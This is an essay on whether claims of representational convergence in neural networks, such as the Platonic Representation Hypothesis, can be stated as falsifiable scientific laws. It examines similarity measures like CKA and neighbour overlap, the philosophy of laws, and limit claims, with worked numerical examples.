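# Whether Representational Convergence Claims Can Be Stated as Falsifiable Scientific Laws

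## The convergence hypotheses, how similarity is measured and what a law is

Representational convergence is the idea that neural networks come to represent the world in similar ways, even when trained separately, on different data and for different purposes. A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, or vector, which is the layer's representation of the input. Several research groups have proposed that these representations are similar across networks, and some add that the similarity increases as networks become larger and more capable. The best-known proposal is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (PRH), from Huh, Cheung and colleagues' 2024 paper of the same name.

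A scientific law must be general and must rule out some possible observations. Convergence hypotheses sound like laws of nature, but whether one meets both requirements depends on exactly what it claims and what observation would count against it.

### A picture and its caption

An image model trained only on images might turn a photograph of an apple into a list of a thousand numbers, while a language model trained only on text might turn a caption describing the photograph into a list of four thousand. The two lists can't be compared number by number, because they differ in length and numbers at the same position don't correspond to each other.

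Relations between inputs are easier to compare. If both models are given a second pair, a photograph of an orange and its caption, we can check how close each model places the orange to the apple. Huh and colleagues, who use this example on their project page, count two representations as the same if the similarity of "apple" to "orange" in the text model matches the similarity of the two photographs in the image model, and likewise for every other pair of inputs. They add that the text must be descriptive enough for a fair comparison, because the word "apple" doesn't specify whether the fruit is red or green, which is visible in a photograph.

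Papers on the subject usually call such a match "alignment". That word also refers to the separate problem of making AI systems do what people want, so "similarity" is less ambiguous.

### Four hypotheses

The most fine-grained claim comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied image-recognition networks neuron by neuron. *Zoom In* defines a feature as a direction in a layer's space of activations, often a single neuron, that responds to something like a curve or a dog's head, and a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Its universality claim is "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The paper calls this claim speculative and the evidence for it anecdotal. The researchers had found curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four families of image network. They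 had also seen a couple of such low-level features recur in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects.

Olah and colleagues also noted that two neurons in different networks may fire on the same pictures but detect different features, such as fur and dogs' bodies. In their view, a better test would first characterise several features, then find those features in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights links them. They left to further work whether the low-level features they had seen were the rule or the exception.

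Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, describe two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, networks that differ in starting point, design or training objective end up with incompatible internals, each good in its own way. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, all successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representations. If the second scenario holds, plugging the internals of one successful model into another should not reduce performance much. And if one model is better than another because it had more data, size or training time, plugging in its internals should improve the weaker one.

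Bansal and colleagues tested both by model stitching, a technique that Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015. The experimenter takes the lower layers of model B and the upper layers of model A, freezes both, and trains only a simple connecting layer between them. The rise in error over the original model A is the stitching penalty. Image networks of the same design that differed only in their random starting weights could be stitched with up to 3% extra error. Stitching between networks trained with human labels and networks trained without them added up to 5%. As a control, they stitched in an untrained network, and the penalty was high, so the connecting layer alone could not explain the low penalties. The second prediction also held, as lower layers from networks with more data, width or training time improved weaker networks when stitched into them.

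Later work gives reason to doubt that a low penalty shows a shared representation. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, extended the method to layers of different shapes. In small networks, they got high accuracy even when they replaced a layer in one network with a layer from a much later stage of another. They suspect that the connecting layer finds a different representation that happens to give similar results. Even if they are right, a high penalty still counts against the Anna Karenina scenario.

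John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis covers far more than neural networks. As he put it in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), most physical systems allow a summary much smaller than the system itself that holds everything relevant to what happens far away. Balls bouncing in a box are an example. Chaos soon wipes out all information about their exact positions and speeds, and what remains is the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. Wentworth split the hypothesis into three parts:

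- Abstractability: such small summaries exist for most physical systems.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of "cognitive architectures" learn and use approximately the same summaries.

He classed the first two as empirical. He regarded convergence as more mathematical, ideally settled by proving theorems, with experiments to find out which theorems to prove. He also wrote that the tools needed to test the hypothesis did not yet exist, and his project was to build them.

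The PRH builds on the Anna Karenina scenario by specifying what representations converge to. According to Huh and colleagues, the representations of networks that differ in objective, training data and modality (the kind of data, such as images or text) "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". In their picture, a world, Z, produces both images, X, and texts, Y. Each is only a projection of Z, like the shadows that the prisoners in Plato's cave see on a wall. The better a network models one projection, the more of Z it has to capture, and so the more it resembles a network trained on the other.

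Huh and colleagues name three pressures that could drive convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. A larger model is more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if one exists. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency is stronger in larger networks. They also prove convergence for a certain family of learners in an idealised world. They limit the claim to systems built to do well at many tasks, and report that robotics does not yet show the same level of convergence. They also concede that two models cannot reach the same representation from inputs that carry different information, and they offer only "a starting point" for a version of the hypothesis that would allow for this.

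### Kernels, neighbours and CKA

To test any of this on whole representations, researchers need a similarity score, a number for how alike two models' representations of the same inputs are. Most scores start from the kernel. If a model $f$ assigns the vector $f(x_i)$ to input $x_i$, its kernel is the table of inner products

$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j)\rangle .$$

An inner product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, so for vectors of a given length it is largest when they point the same way. With 1,000 inputs, the kernel is a 1,000-by-1,000 table of inner products, however many coordinates the vectors have, so a model whose vectors have a thousand coordinates can be compared with one whose vectors have four thousand. When an image model is compared with a language model, row 5 corresponds to the fifth photograph in one table and to its caption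 in the other.

The kernel leaves out the coordinates of a model's vectors. Rotating all the vectors together changes what each neuron responds to but keeps every inner product the same. A kernel therefore doesn't show which neuron responds to what, which is the subject of Olah and colleagues' claim.

Huh and colleagues rely mainly on neighbour overlap, or mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN). For each input $i$, take the set $S_f(i)$ of the $k$ other inputs that model $f$ places closest to it, and the corresponding set $S_g(i)$ for model $g$. The score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

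$$\mathrm{mKNN}(f,g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_f(i)\cap S_g(i)|}{k}.$$

If the image model's ten nearest neighbours of the apple photograph and the language model's ten nearest neighbours of its caption share two items, the apple contributes 0.2. The score runs from 0 to 1. Unrelated representations score above 0 on average, because two random sets of neighbours sometimes overlap. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that their expected score is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours among $n$ inputs, which is just under 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

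Neighbour overlap deliberately ignores the order of the ten nearest neighbours, how far away they are, and how everything else is arranged. Two models could disagree about whether an apple is more like a lorry or a cathedral and still score 1, as long as neither object is among the ten nearest. The definition is also less settled than the formula suggests, because a table in the PRH paper describes the measure as intersection over union. That would give the apple 2/18, or about 0.11, instead of 0.2.

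Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole table. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought it into the study of neural networks. First centre each kernel, so that a constant offset in the vectors makes no difference; call the results $\bar K$ and $\bar L$. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\bar K \bar L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\bar K \bar K)\,\mathrm{tr}(\bar L \bar L)}} .$$

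The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two tables, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. A survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, each treated as a single long vector.

CKA stays the same when a representation is rotated or uniformly rescaled, but changes when its geometry is altered in any other way, such as by stretching one coordinate more than the others. Kornblith and colleagues intended this, and proved that a score that no invertible linear transformation changes cannot distinguish representations once the vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs. They also tested whether different scores could match a layer in one network to the corresponding layer in another, using ten image networks of identical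 design with different random starting weights. CKA succeeded 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the best of the older scores based on canonical correlation 15.1%.

CKA also has limitations, and Bansal and colleagues list several. Appending a thousand random coordinates to a representation lowers CKA, even though nothing useful has changed. The score is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two representations is better. The difference between 0.9 and 0.8 has no clear meaning, whereas a stitching penalty of 3% is easy to interpret. CKA also ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 on the pairs of networks trained with and without labels, even though those pairs stitched together well.

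Whether two networks count as similar can depend on the measure used. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt write in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* that common measures often disagree even about whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. Kornblith and colleagues had already called measuring similarity "an ill-defined problem", because it is unclear which aspects of a representation to focus on.

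### The evidence of 2024

Signs of a size trend, a change in similarity as models grow, predate the PRH. Kornblith and colleagues trained image networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and found that wider networks had more similar representations, with CKA approaching 1. Huh and colleagues cite this result and add two main comparisons.

The first comparison is among 78 vision models. Huh and colleagues ran each model on 1,000 photographs from the validation set of Places-365, a collection of scenes, and computed neighbour overlap with $k = 10$ for pairs of models. They measured each model's competence by fitting a simple classifier on its representations for each of the 19 tasks in the VTAB benchmark. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. When they grouped the models by how many tasks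 they solved, models in the more competent groups were more similar to one another than models in the weaker groups were.

The mix of 78 models limits what this result can show about scale. Seventeen are vision transformers, ranging from tiny to giant, but 49 share the same small architecture, ResNet-18, and differ only in their training data, much of which is synthetic images. Because those 49 are the same size, a rise in similarity with competence among them reflects better training data rather than scale.

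The second comparison, which made the hypothesis famous, is between language models and vision models. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images with their captions from a Wikipedia data set. They ran the captions through language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and the images through vision transformers trained in several ways, including CLIP, which is trained on images and captions together. For each pair of models they computed neighbour overlap, again with ten neighbours.

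This required several choices. A language model produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so they averaged these vectors within each layer. Using only the last token's vector showed no strong similarity. They also cut off extreme values and scaled every vector to the same length. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models should agree, so they compared layers pair by pair and kept the highest score.

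The better a language model predicted a sample of web text, the more closely its neighbourhoods matched those of the vision models, and better vision models matched the language models more closely. CLIP models scored higher than the others, as expected, but lost some of that lead after further training on image classification alone. In a smaller experiment, Huh and colleagues had a language model shorten very detailed captions to various lengths, and similarity was higher when the captions kept more detail. This fits their explanation that sparse captions lower the scores.

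Here too, the horizontal axis is performance, not size. The two usually rise together within a family of models, but the claim that similarity rises with the number of parameters is different from the claim that it rises with skill at prediction. A small model that predicts well would help tell them apart.

The highest score was about 0.16, meaning that the best-matched pair agreed, on average, on fewer than two neighbours in ten. This is far below the maximum of 1 but well above the 0.01 that chance would give a single pair of layers, though keeping the best of many layer pairs raises the chance figure somewhat. Huh and colleagues ask, without answering, whether 0.16 indicates strong similarity with the remainder being noise, or poor similarity with major differences still to explain.

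They openly report that they turned to neighbour overlap after CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They judged CKA too strict, reasoning that it may not matter how a model relates an orange to Bill Gates. To see what made the difference, they devised a score that shifts from CKA to something close to neighbour overlap as one considers fewer neighbours, and the trend became clearer as the number fell. This is reasonable as exploration but weaker as a test, because they chose the measure that produced the evidence after another had failed to produce it.

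This evidence dates from 2024, and others have since contested it. Gröger and colleagues found that a model's width and depth inflate raw scores, and that after correction the trend in CKA-like measures largely disappears while agreement about neighbours remains. Two later papers accept that raw scores need such correction and build on it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) retests the same 1,024 pairs with corrected scores, including some that account for distance. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend persists in newer models as long as the captions are clean and informative enough.

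### Laws and falsifiability

Philosophers disagree about what laws of nature are, but less about what conditions a statement must meet to be one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* lists conditions that the two main rival schools share. A law must be a factual truth, such as that sulphur boils at 444.6 °C, rather than a logical one, such as that every number has a double. It must hold at every time and place and contain no proper names. It may be universal or statistical, so a law can concern averages and probabilities.

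The rule that laws can't contain proper names is awkward for convergence claims. The PRH experiments concern particular models and datasets, including LLaMA, CLIP, Wikipedia captions and Places-365. A law would have to replace these names with kinds, such as "language models trained to predict text" or "captions that carry at least a given amount of information about the image", and it would then cover models and captions that nobody has tested.

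A law must also cover untried cases. Reutlinger, Schurz and colleagues (2024) describe the traditional view of physical laws as true, universal statements that support counterfactual claims, which are claims about what would have happened under other conditions. The law that copper conducts electricity implies that a copper coin would have conducted if someone had connected it to a battery, whereas the fact that every coin in a certain pocket is silver doesn't imply that a copper coin would have turned to silver there. A convergence law would likewise have to imply something about models nobody has built, for example, that if a network had been ten times larger, its neighbourhoods would have agreed more with those of a given vision model. Reutlinger and colleagues add that the traditional view may not fit sciences such as biology and psychology, which leaves room for laws with a narrower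 scope.

The third demand is prediction. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want a theory of neural networks to make unambiguous quantitative predictions that simple, repeatable measurements can check. They give neural scaling laws as examples of simple empirical laws, alongside the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm. Scaling laws are fitted equations for a model's error as a function of its size, data and computation. Although they are optimistic about a science of deep learning, Simon, Kunin and colleagues do not list convergence among its laws. They class shared representations as universal phenomena, whose role in their scheme is to clarify what needs explaining.

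Falsifiability comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, whose *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* appeared in German in 1934 and in English in 1959. A statement is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. This depends on what the statement implies, not on whether anyone has made the observation or ever will. Popper's idea rests on an asymmetry between proof and refutation. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans proves it. The reverse holds for "there is a white swan somewhere", which one white swan proves and no failed search contradicts. Popper also required the contrary observation to be reproducible, so he did not think a single stray report was enough to overturn a theory.

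The encyclopedia entry *Falsifiability* gives the simplest version of the logic, which is that a hypothesis is false if it implies a checkable prediction that turns out to be false. In practice, a prediction seldom follows from the hypothesis alone. Predicting from the PRH that neighbour overlap will rise on Wikipedia captions requires assuming that averaging over tokens preserves what the language model represents, that the captions describe their images well enough, and that ten neighbours is a sensible number. Philosophers call these auxiliary assumptions, and when a prediction fails, the reason may be that one of them is false rather than the hypothesis.

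Some of the hypotheses of 2020 to 2024 start closer to meeting this standard than others. A stitching experiment could contradict the Anna Karenina scenario's predictions, once someone fixes how successful a model must be and how large a penalty is too large. The PRH in its original wording can't be tested this way, because "are converging" doesn't specify a score, a rate or a population of models. Its proposers could read a top score of 0.16 as either strong or weak alignment.

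A more exact version could take one of three forms. The first is a limit claim about what similarity approaches as scale grows without bound, such as the claim that the similarity score of any two sufficiently general models tends to 1. The second is a tendency claim that similarity rises with scale on average over a stated population of models, with exceptions allowed. The third is a claim that follows from its own assumptions, by proof or by definition. For example, a theorem might establish that all learners of a certain kind, in a certain idealised world, must arrive at the same kernel.

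## What exactly is claimed to be shared

The claim that "representations converge" is incomplete without specifying what approaches a limit or follows a tendency. Two researchers could agree on every number that a pair of models produces and still disagree about whether the models have converged. One may mean that the models resemble each other, while the other may mean that they resemble each other more than smaller models do, or that both are coming to resemble the world.

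### Three claims in one hypothesis

The PRH combines three claims, that separately trained models have similar representations, that the similarity rises with scale, and that the endpoint is a model of reality. The first can be true without the second. If every vision model, small or large, shared six neighbours in ten with every other, the models would be similar at every size. Similarity could also rise without the endpoint being accurate. If developers all switched to the same flawed training set, overlap might rise from one neighbour in ten to nine because the models were converging on that data set and its flaws.

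Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, divide the claims more finely. Their own hypothesis is only that embeddings (another word for representations) from different languages and modalities have a common structure. They separate this from four further claims: that the common structure is growing, that it is accurate, that its accuracy is increasing, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. All four depend on a common structure existing, but several are independent of one another. For instance, accuracy could rise without the models becoming more alike. In their view, Huh and colleagues defend all five claims without really distinguishing them.

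### What a similarity score can show

Neighbour overlap and CKA are both calculated from two sets of vectors, one from each model, and neither formula refers to what the inputs depict. A high score is direct evidence that two models are similar, and a series of scores measured the same way, from small models to large ones, is direct evidence of a trend. But even a perfect score would not show whether the shared structure came from the world, the habits of people who write captions, or the design of the networks.

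Network design can strongly affect similarity scores. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports a CKA of 0.864 for networks with random weights and only 0.612 for trained networks. The random networks had learned nothing, so a high similarity score need not reflect any knowledge of the world. The result may be partly due to CKA itself, which tends to be high in wide models, and it may not hold for neighbour overlap.

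Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, give a more general reason, which improving the scores would not remove. They draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that causes and correlations don't settle what a mental state is about. Suppose a pattern of brain activity occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. The pattern correlates with dogs, with the wider class of dogs and badly lit horses, and with a certain arrangement of light on the retina. The horse caused an error if the pattern represents dogs, but not if it represents the wider class, and the correlations are the same either way. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and finding a second brain or neural network with the same correlations doesn't solve it.

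One family of answers, teleosemantics, ties what a state represents to its function. Evolution can supply that function in animals, and the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows learning and feedback to supply it too, which would let neural networks qualify. Evidence about content would then come from which activations a model's later layers use and how those activations contribute to success or failure at a task. Landau and Keren suggest looking for this evidence with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour. They also present Gröger and colleagues' correction for model width as a practical instance of Fodor's problem, but the connection is loose. The correction removes chance resemblance between two models, and even a perfectly corrected score would not establish what either model represents.

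Huh and colleagues offer some evidence beyond comparisons between models. They reason that if models are converging on a more accurate representation of reality, the more similar ones should also perform better. Language models whose neighbourhoods were closer to those of DINOv2, a vision model, did score higher on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical problems. This connects similarity with competence, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy, because larger models could become both more similar and more competent whatever the source of the similarity.

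### Objections to "reality" as the endpoint

Ramidi and Scharp accept the similarity but reject the PRH, partly because they find it unclear what representations are supposed to converge to. Huh and colleagues describe an idealised world as a series of events drawn from a probability distribution, and write that knowing this distribution would constitute a world model. Ramidi and Scharp object that the distribution generates the events and isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. Knowledge of the distribution would be a representation, but then the hypothesis needs an account of what that knowledge is.

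In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", the most likely account of what networks share is mathematical. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two events is the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than they would by chance. A network has the world model if the inner products of its vectors equal the PMI of every pair of events, up to a constant.

Even with this account, Ramidi and Scharp deny that shared structure is a sign of fundamental reality. The word "dragon" lies near the words for "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons lie near pictures of serpents and monsters, but dragons do not exist. Words such as "hot" raise a different difficulty. The same lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been warmed and hot to one that has been cooled, so "hot" seems to describe our experience at least as much as the water.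 Ramidi and Scharp instead explain the shared structure by saying that people experience things in certain combinations and reproduce those combinations in texts and pictures. For example, "mountain" and "trail" occur together in writing because hikers encounter mountains and trails together.

Two other papers also accept the similarity but propose a different endpoint. *Reality and Practice* accepts both the observed convergence and the use of kernels to describe it, but treats the Platonic framing as something the mathematics doesn't require. In its alternative, which draws on Wittgenstein's later work, human practice connects vision with language, and the shared geometry is a snapshot of that practice, so the endpoint would move as the practice changed.

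*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts the realist view of a world model as a mirror of nature with the pragmatist view of it as a map for action. On the pragmatist view, vision and language models become similar because they face overlapping demands, and models with different purposes may develop different but equally good representations. Huh and colleagues already exempt special-purpose systems from the PRH, so the two views disagree only about general-purpose models, where the PRH implies a single endpoint and the pragmatist view allows several.

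### The shared distribution as the Platonic object

The best reply for the PRH is that it doesn't need a metaphysical claim about ultimate reality. In Huh and colleagues' idealised world, an event can be "any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning". They add in a footnote that, according to some scholars, Plato's allegory rejects the idea of a true world state. On that reading, they suggest, the joint distribution of the observations is itself the Platonic reality.

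This modest reading answers several of the objections. A drawing of a dragon and the word "dragon" are both observations, and models can share the statistics of what occurs with what whether or not dragons exist. No one has to show that a particular activation is about dogs. Landau and Keren recognise this reading and aim their criticism at the stronger one. The endpoint is the same co-occurrence statistic that *Reality and Practice* finds in the mathematics. But the stronger reading also has a basis in what Huh and colleagues wrote. They describe models recovering better representations "of the actual world outside the cave", and compare their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on truth.

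On the modest reading, one can try to measure the endpoint. Huh and colleagues did this on a small scale with colours. They built one representation of colour from how often colours occur together in CIFAR-10 images, and took others from language models trained on text. Both kinds roughly reproduced the layout of colours in human perception. Colour is a favourable case because pictures and texts both carry a lot of information about it. An equivalent test for "freedom of speech" would be much harder to design.

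The PMI table is also only one possible endpoint. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, note that there is no consensus about what representations converge to, and propose a table of which objects have which attributes. In their model, each representation is approximately a weighted sum of vectors, one for each attribute the object has, plus noise. The table is the same for all networks, but the weights and vectors vary. They tested this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a representation into a small number of active features. The features of image and text models were often more similar than the original representations were. Their model would also explain why two networks might place the same objects close together but at different distances, since objects with many attributes in common end up near each other whatever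 the exact weights.

An experiment could count against either the PMI table or the attribute table, but it is less clear that any could count against the PRH's claim about reality. Huh and colleagues call their own formalisation "just one concrete candidate", so if it failed, a defender could propose another.

### What a testable statement must fix

The claims about similarity and its trend are closer to being testable, but they too need more detail. A falsifiable version has to fix at least seven things:

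- Models: which population the claim covers, and whether it includes systems such as robot controllers.
- Inputs: what kind, and how many. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 inputs but the nearest 0.001% of a million, so the same score tests much finer distinctions on the larger set.
- Scale variable: parameters, training data or computation, as distinct from performance.
- Relation compared: for example, who is near whom, or how far apart everything is.
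- Tolerance: how much disagreement is acceptable, which the PRH leaves open.
- Layers: one layer chosen in advance, or the best match among all pairs of layers.
- Processing: what happens to the vectors before the comparison. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, turned a rising trend into a falling one for one family of language models just by changing this step.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) adds two distinctions. The first is between representations and concepts. A simple map might translate one model's vectors into another's even though the individual features inside them don't match one to one. The second is between single inputs and distributions. Two models could produce clouds of vectors with exactly the same shape, but with the vector for an apple in one cloud where the vector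 for a lorry is in the other. In the paper's experiments with real models, training for a match between distributions did not reliably produce a match on individual inputs. The PRH experiments compare whole representations, input by input, so they don't directly test whether the models share concepts.

### Ordering criteria by strength

Shi and colleagues organise these choices into a single scheme. They call a full rule for accepting or rejecting a pair of models a criterion. It consists of a relation among the inputs, a way of measuring disagreement about that relation, a tolerance, and a protocol that covers layers, processing and any correction for chance. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models it accepts is also accepted by the other. If $\mathcal{A}_Q$ is the set of pairs that criterion $Q$ accepts, then

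$$Q_2 \text{ is stronger than } Q_1 \quad\text{if}\quad \mathcal{A}_{Q_2} \subseteq \mathcal{A}_{Q_1}.$$

Criteria ordered in this way form a lattice, which means that any two criteria, even if neither is above the other, have a least criterion above both and a greatest criterion below both. The one above accepts a pair of models only if both of the original criteria do, and the one below accepts it if either does.

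With exact agreement and a fixed protocol, the main relations form a chain. Each row below determines every row beneath it:

| Relation on which the models agree | Differences it allows | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| All distances | Rotating or shifting a whole representation | The PRH's idealised learners |
| All distances, up to a common factor | Also uniform rescaling | A linear CKA of 1 |
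| The order of all distances, shortest to longest | Also any stretching that keeps this order | Rank correlation of distances |
| Each input's ranking of the others by distance | Also changes that reorder distances measured from different inputs | Questions such as "is the apple nearer the orange or the lorry?" |
| Each input's $k$ nearest neighbours | Also any reordering within or beyond the $k$ | Neighbour overlap |

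Shi and colleagues place the PRH at the top of the table because of its idealised analysis, in which all the learners arrive at the same kernel up to a constant. Adding a constant $c$ to every entry of the kernel doesn't change the squared distance between inputs $i$ and $j$, which is $K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$, because $c + c - 2c = 0$. The main evidence for the PRH, neighbour overlap, is at the bottom of the table. The PRH's placement is fair because Huh and colleagues also write in their abstract that vision and language models measure distance between datapoints more and more alike as they get larger, although the official statement of the PRH mentions only a "shared statistical model", which might require less than equal distances.

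After correcting the scores, Gröger and colleagues proposed the weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities "are converging to shared local neighborhood relationships". It keeps the claim of convergence but drops the claims about matching distances and about reality. They present it as a refinement of the PRH, not a refutation. Two models that match in every distance must also match in their neighbours, so the PRH implies the Aristotelian hypothesis, but not the reverse.

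Not every relation fits into the chain. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* uses minimum spanning trees, among other measures. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. The order of all distances determines this tree, but the tree and the neighbours don't determine each other. For example, when inputs lie on a line, the tree links each one to the next. If they lie at 0, 1, 3 and 7 in one model and at 0, 3, 4 and 8 in another, the trees are identical, but the second input's nearest neighbour is the first input in one model and the third in the other. A study that compares trees and a study that compares neighbours could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same two models without either being mistaken.

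### Four inputs in two models

A small example shows how much room there is between the top and the bottom of the chain. Suppose that two models each represent four inputs by a single number. Model A places them at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and model B at 0, 1, 10 and 100. The distances are:

| Pair of inputs | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 10 |
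| 3 and 4 | 4 | 90 |
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 99 |
| 1 and 4 | 7 | 100 |

In both models, inputs 1 and 2 are each other's nearest neighbours, input 3's nearest neighbour is input 2, and input 4's is input 3. Neighbour overlap at $k = 1$ is therefore 1. All six distances also have the same order in both models, since both columns increase from top to bottom.

The distances themselves are very different. The longest is 7 times the shortest in model A and 100 times the shortest in model B. With one number per input, linear CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the two lists of positions. If $\bar x_i$ and $\bar y_i$ are the positions in A and B after subtracting each model's average,

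$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \bar x_i \bar y_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \bar x_i^2 \,\sum_i \bar y_i^2} = \frac{425.75^2}{28.75 \times 7020.75} \approx 0.90.$$

This pair passes a test for identical neighbours but fails one for identical distances. It passes a test based on CKA if the threshold is 0.85 but fails at 0.95. The measures can disagree much more with more inputs and longer vectors. Shi and colleagues constructed representations that agree on the order of every distance but have a CKA close to zero. But they found that this kind of stretching explains almost none of the mismatch between real vision and language models.

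Strength in this sense matches Popper's idea that a statement tells us more about the world the more it rules out. The claim that two models agree on all distances rules out the pair A and B, while the claim that they agree on nearest neighbours allows it, along with every other pair whose distances differ but whose neighbours match. The PRH is therefore easier to falsify and would tell us more if it were true. The PRH could have failed the test of whether neighbour overlap rises, so passing gives it some support, but the less informative Aristotelian hypothesis passes the same test.

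This ordering is guaranteed only when agreement is exact, which does not happen in experiments. Suppose that model C places four inputs at 0, 1, 2.01 and 4, and model D places them at 0, 1, 1.99 and 4. CKA is above 0.9999 because the positions are almost identical. But the second input's nearest neighbour is the first input in C and the third in D, so neighbour overlap is only 0.75. C and D therefore meet a criterion that requires a CKA of at least 0.95 but fail one that requires perfect neighbour overlap, while A and B do the reverse, so neither criterion is stronger than the other.

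Width can cause a larger failure of the same kind. Shi and colleagues point out that, with the number of inputs fixed, the CKA of two unrelated representations approaches 1 as their vectors gain dimensions, while their expected neighbour overlap stays at chance level. Models that share nothing could then pass a demanding CKA threshold. So although the PRH implies the Aristotelian hypothesis when agreement is exact, a test of one with a given tolerance doesn't automatically test the other.

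## Claims about the limit of increasing scale

In their official statement of the PRH, Huh and colleagues claim only that networks "are converging". But they also write that models' alignment with the underlying world increases "toward a convergent point as a function of scale". Taken literally, this is a claim about what happens as scale grows without bound.

Writing it out in full takes a scale variable, such as the number of parameters, and a measure of difference between two models, such as one minus their neighbour overlap. The claim is then that for every tolerance, however small, there is a scale beyond which every pair of models in the population differs by less than that tolerance. If $N_f$ is the scale of model $f$ and $d(f,g)$ is the difference between $f$ and $g$,

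$$\text{for every } \varepsilon>0 \text{ there is an } N_\varepsilon \text{ such that } d(f,g)<\varepsilon \text{ for every } f,g \text{ with } N_f, N_g \ge N_\varepsilon .$$

In this version, similarity tends to 1. A weaker version replaces 1 with some lower value and has the same logic.

### Why no finite set of scores can decide it

Suppose the tolerance is 0.1, so that two models must share nine neighbours in ten, and two models with 100 billion parameters share only two in ten. This doesn't contradict the claim that a sufficient scale exists, because the claim doesn't specify that scale. It might be a trillion parameters, or ten trillion if models with a trillion also fall short.

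Success would be just as inconclusive. Even if a thousand pairs of models above 100 billion parameters all shared nine neighbours in ten, the next pair, or a still larger one, might not. The claim also covers a tolerance of 0.01, and even if no pair ever fell short of nine in ten, that would not show that the claim holds at 0.01.

A single observation can refute a simple "for every" claim or prove a simple "there is" claim, but it can do neither for a claim that puts a "there is" between two "for every"s. A claim of convergence in the limit has this form, because it says that for every tolerance, there is a scale beyond which every pair of models differs by no more than that tolerance. Its denial is no easier to establish, because it says that for some tolerance, however large the scale, some pair beyond it differs by more.

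### Two curves that fit the same scores

An example with invented numbers shows how little the early part of a trend reveals about its limit. Let $N$ be the number of parameters in billions, and suppose that the similarity score follows one of two curves, each of the form "limit minus a power of $N$":

$$s_A(N) = 1 - 0.90\,N^{-0.0234}, \qquad s_B(N) = 0.20 - 0.10\,N^{-0.3}.$$

| Billions of parameters | Curve A | Curve B |
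|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.129 | 0.134 |
| 16 | 0.157 | 0.156 |
| 100 | 0.192 | 0.175 |
| 1,000 | 0.234 | 0.187 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.20 |

Between 1 billion and 16 billion parameters, the curves differ by little more than 0.005 at most, which a change of captions could easily hide. Yet the limit is agreement on every neighbour for curve A and on only two in ten for curve B. The curves stay close over this range because curve A approaches its higher limit more slowly. Each doubling of $N$ removes 1.6% of the remaining distance to the limit on curve A and 19% on curve B. Curve A reaches 0.5 only at about 80 billion billion parameters.

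Either curve becomes testable once someone commits to it. A claim that every pair of models scores at least $s_A(N)$ would be contradicted by a reproducible score of 0.15 at 100 billion parameters. This test is possible because the formula gives a definite scale for each tolerance, instead of only asserting that one exists. A claim that no pair will ever score above 0.20 is also testable, since a single pair at 0.25 would refute it. Under curve A, scores would pass 0.20 at about 153 billion parameters.

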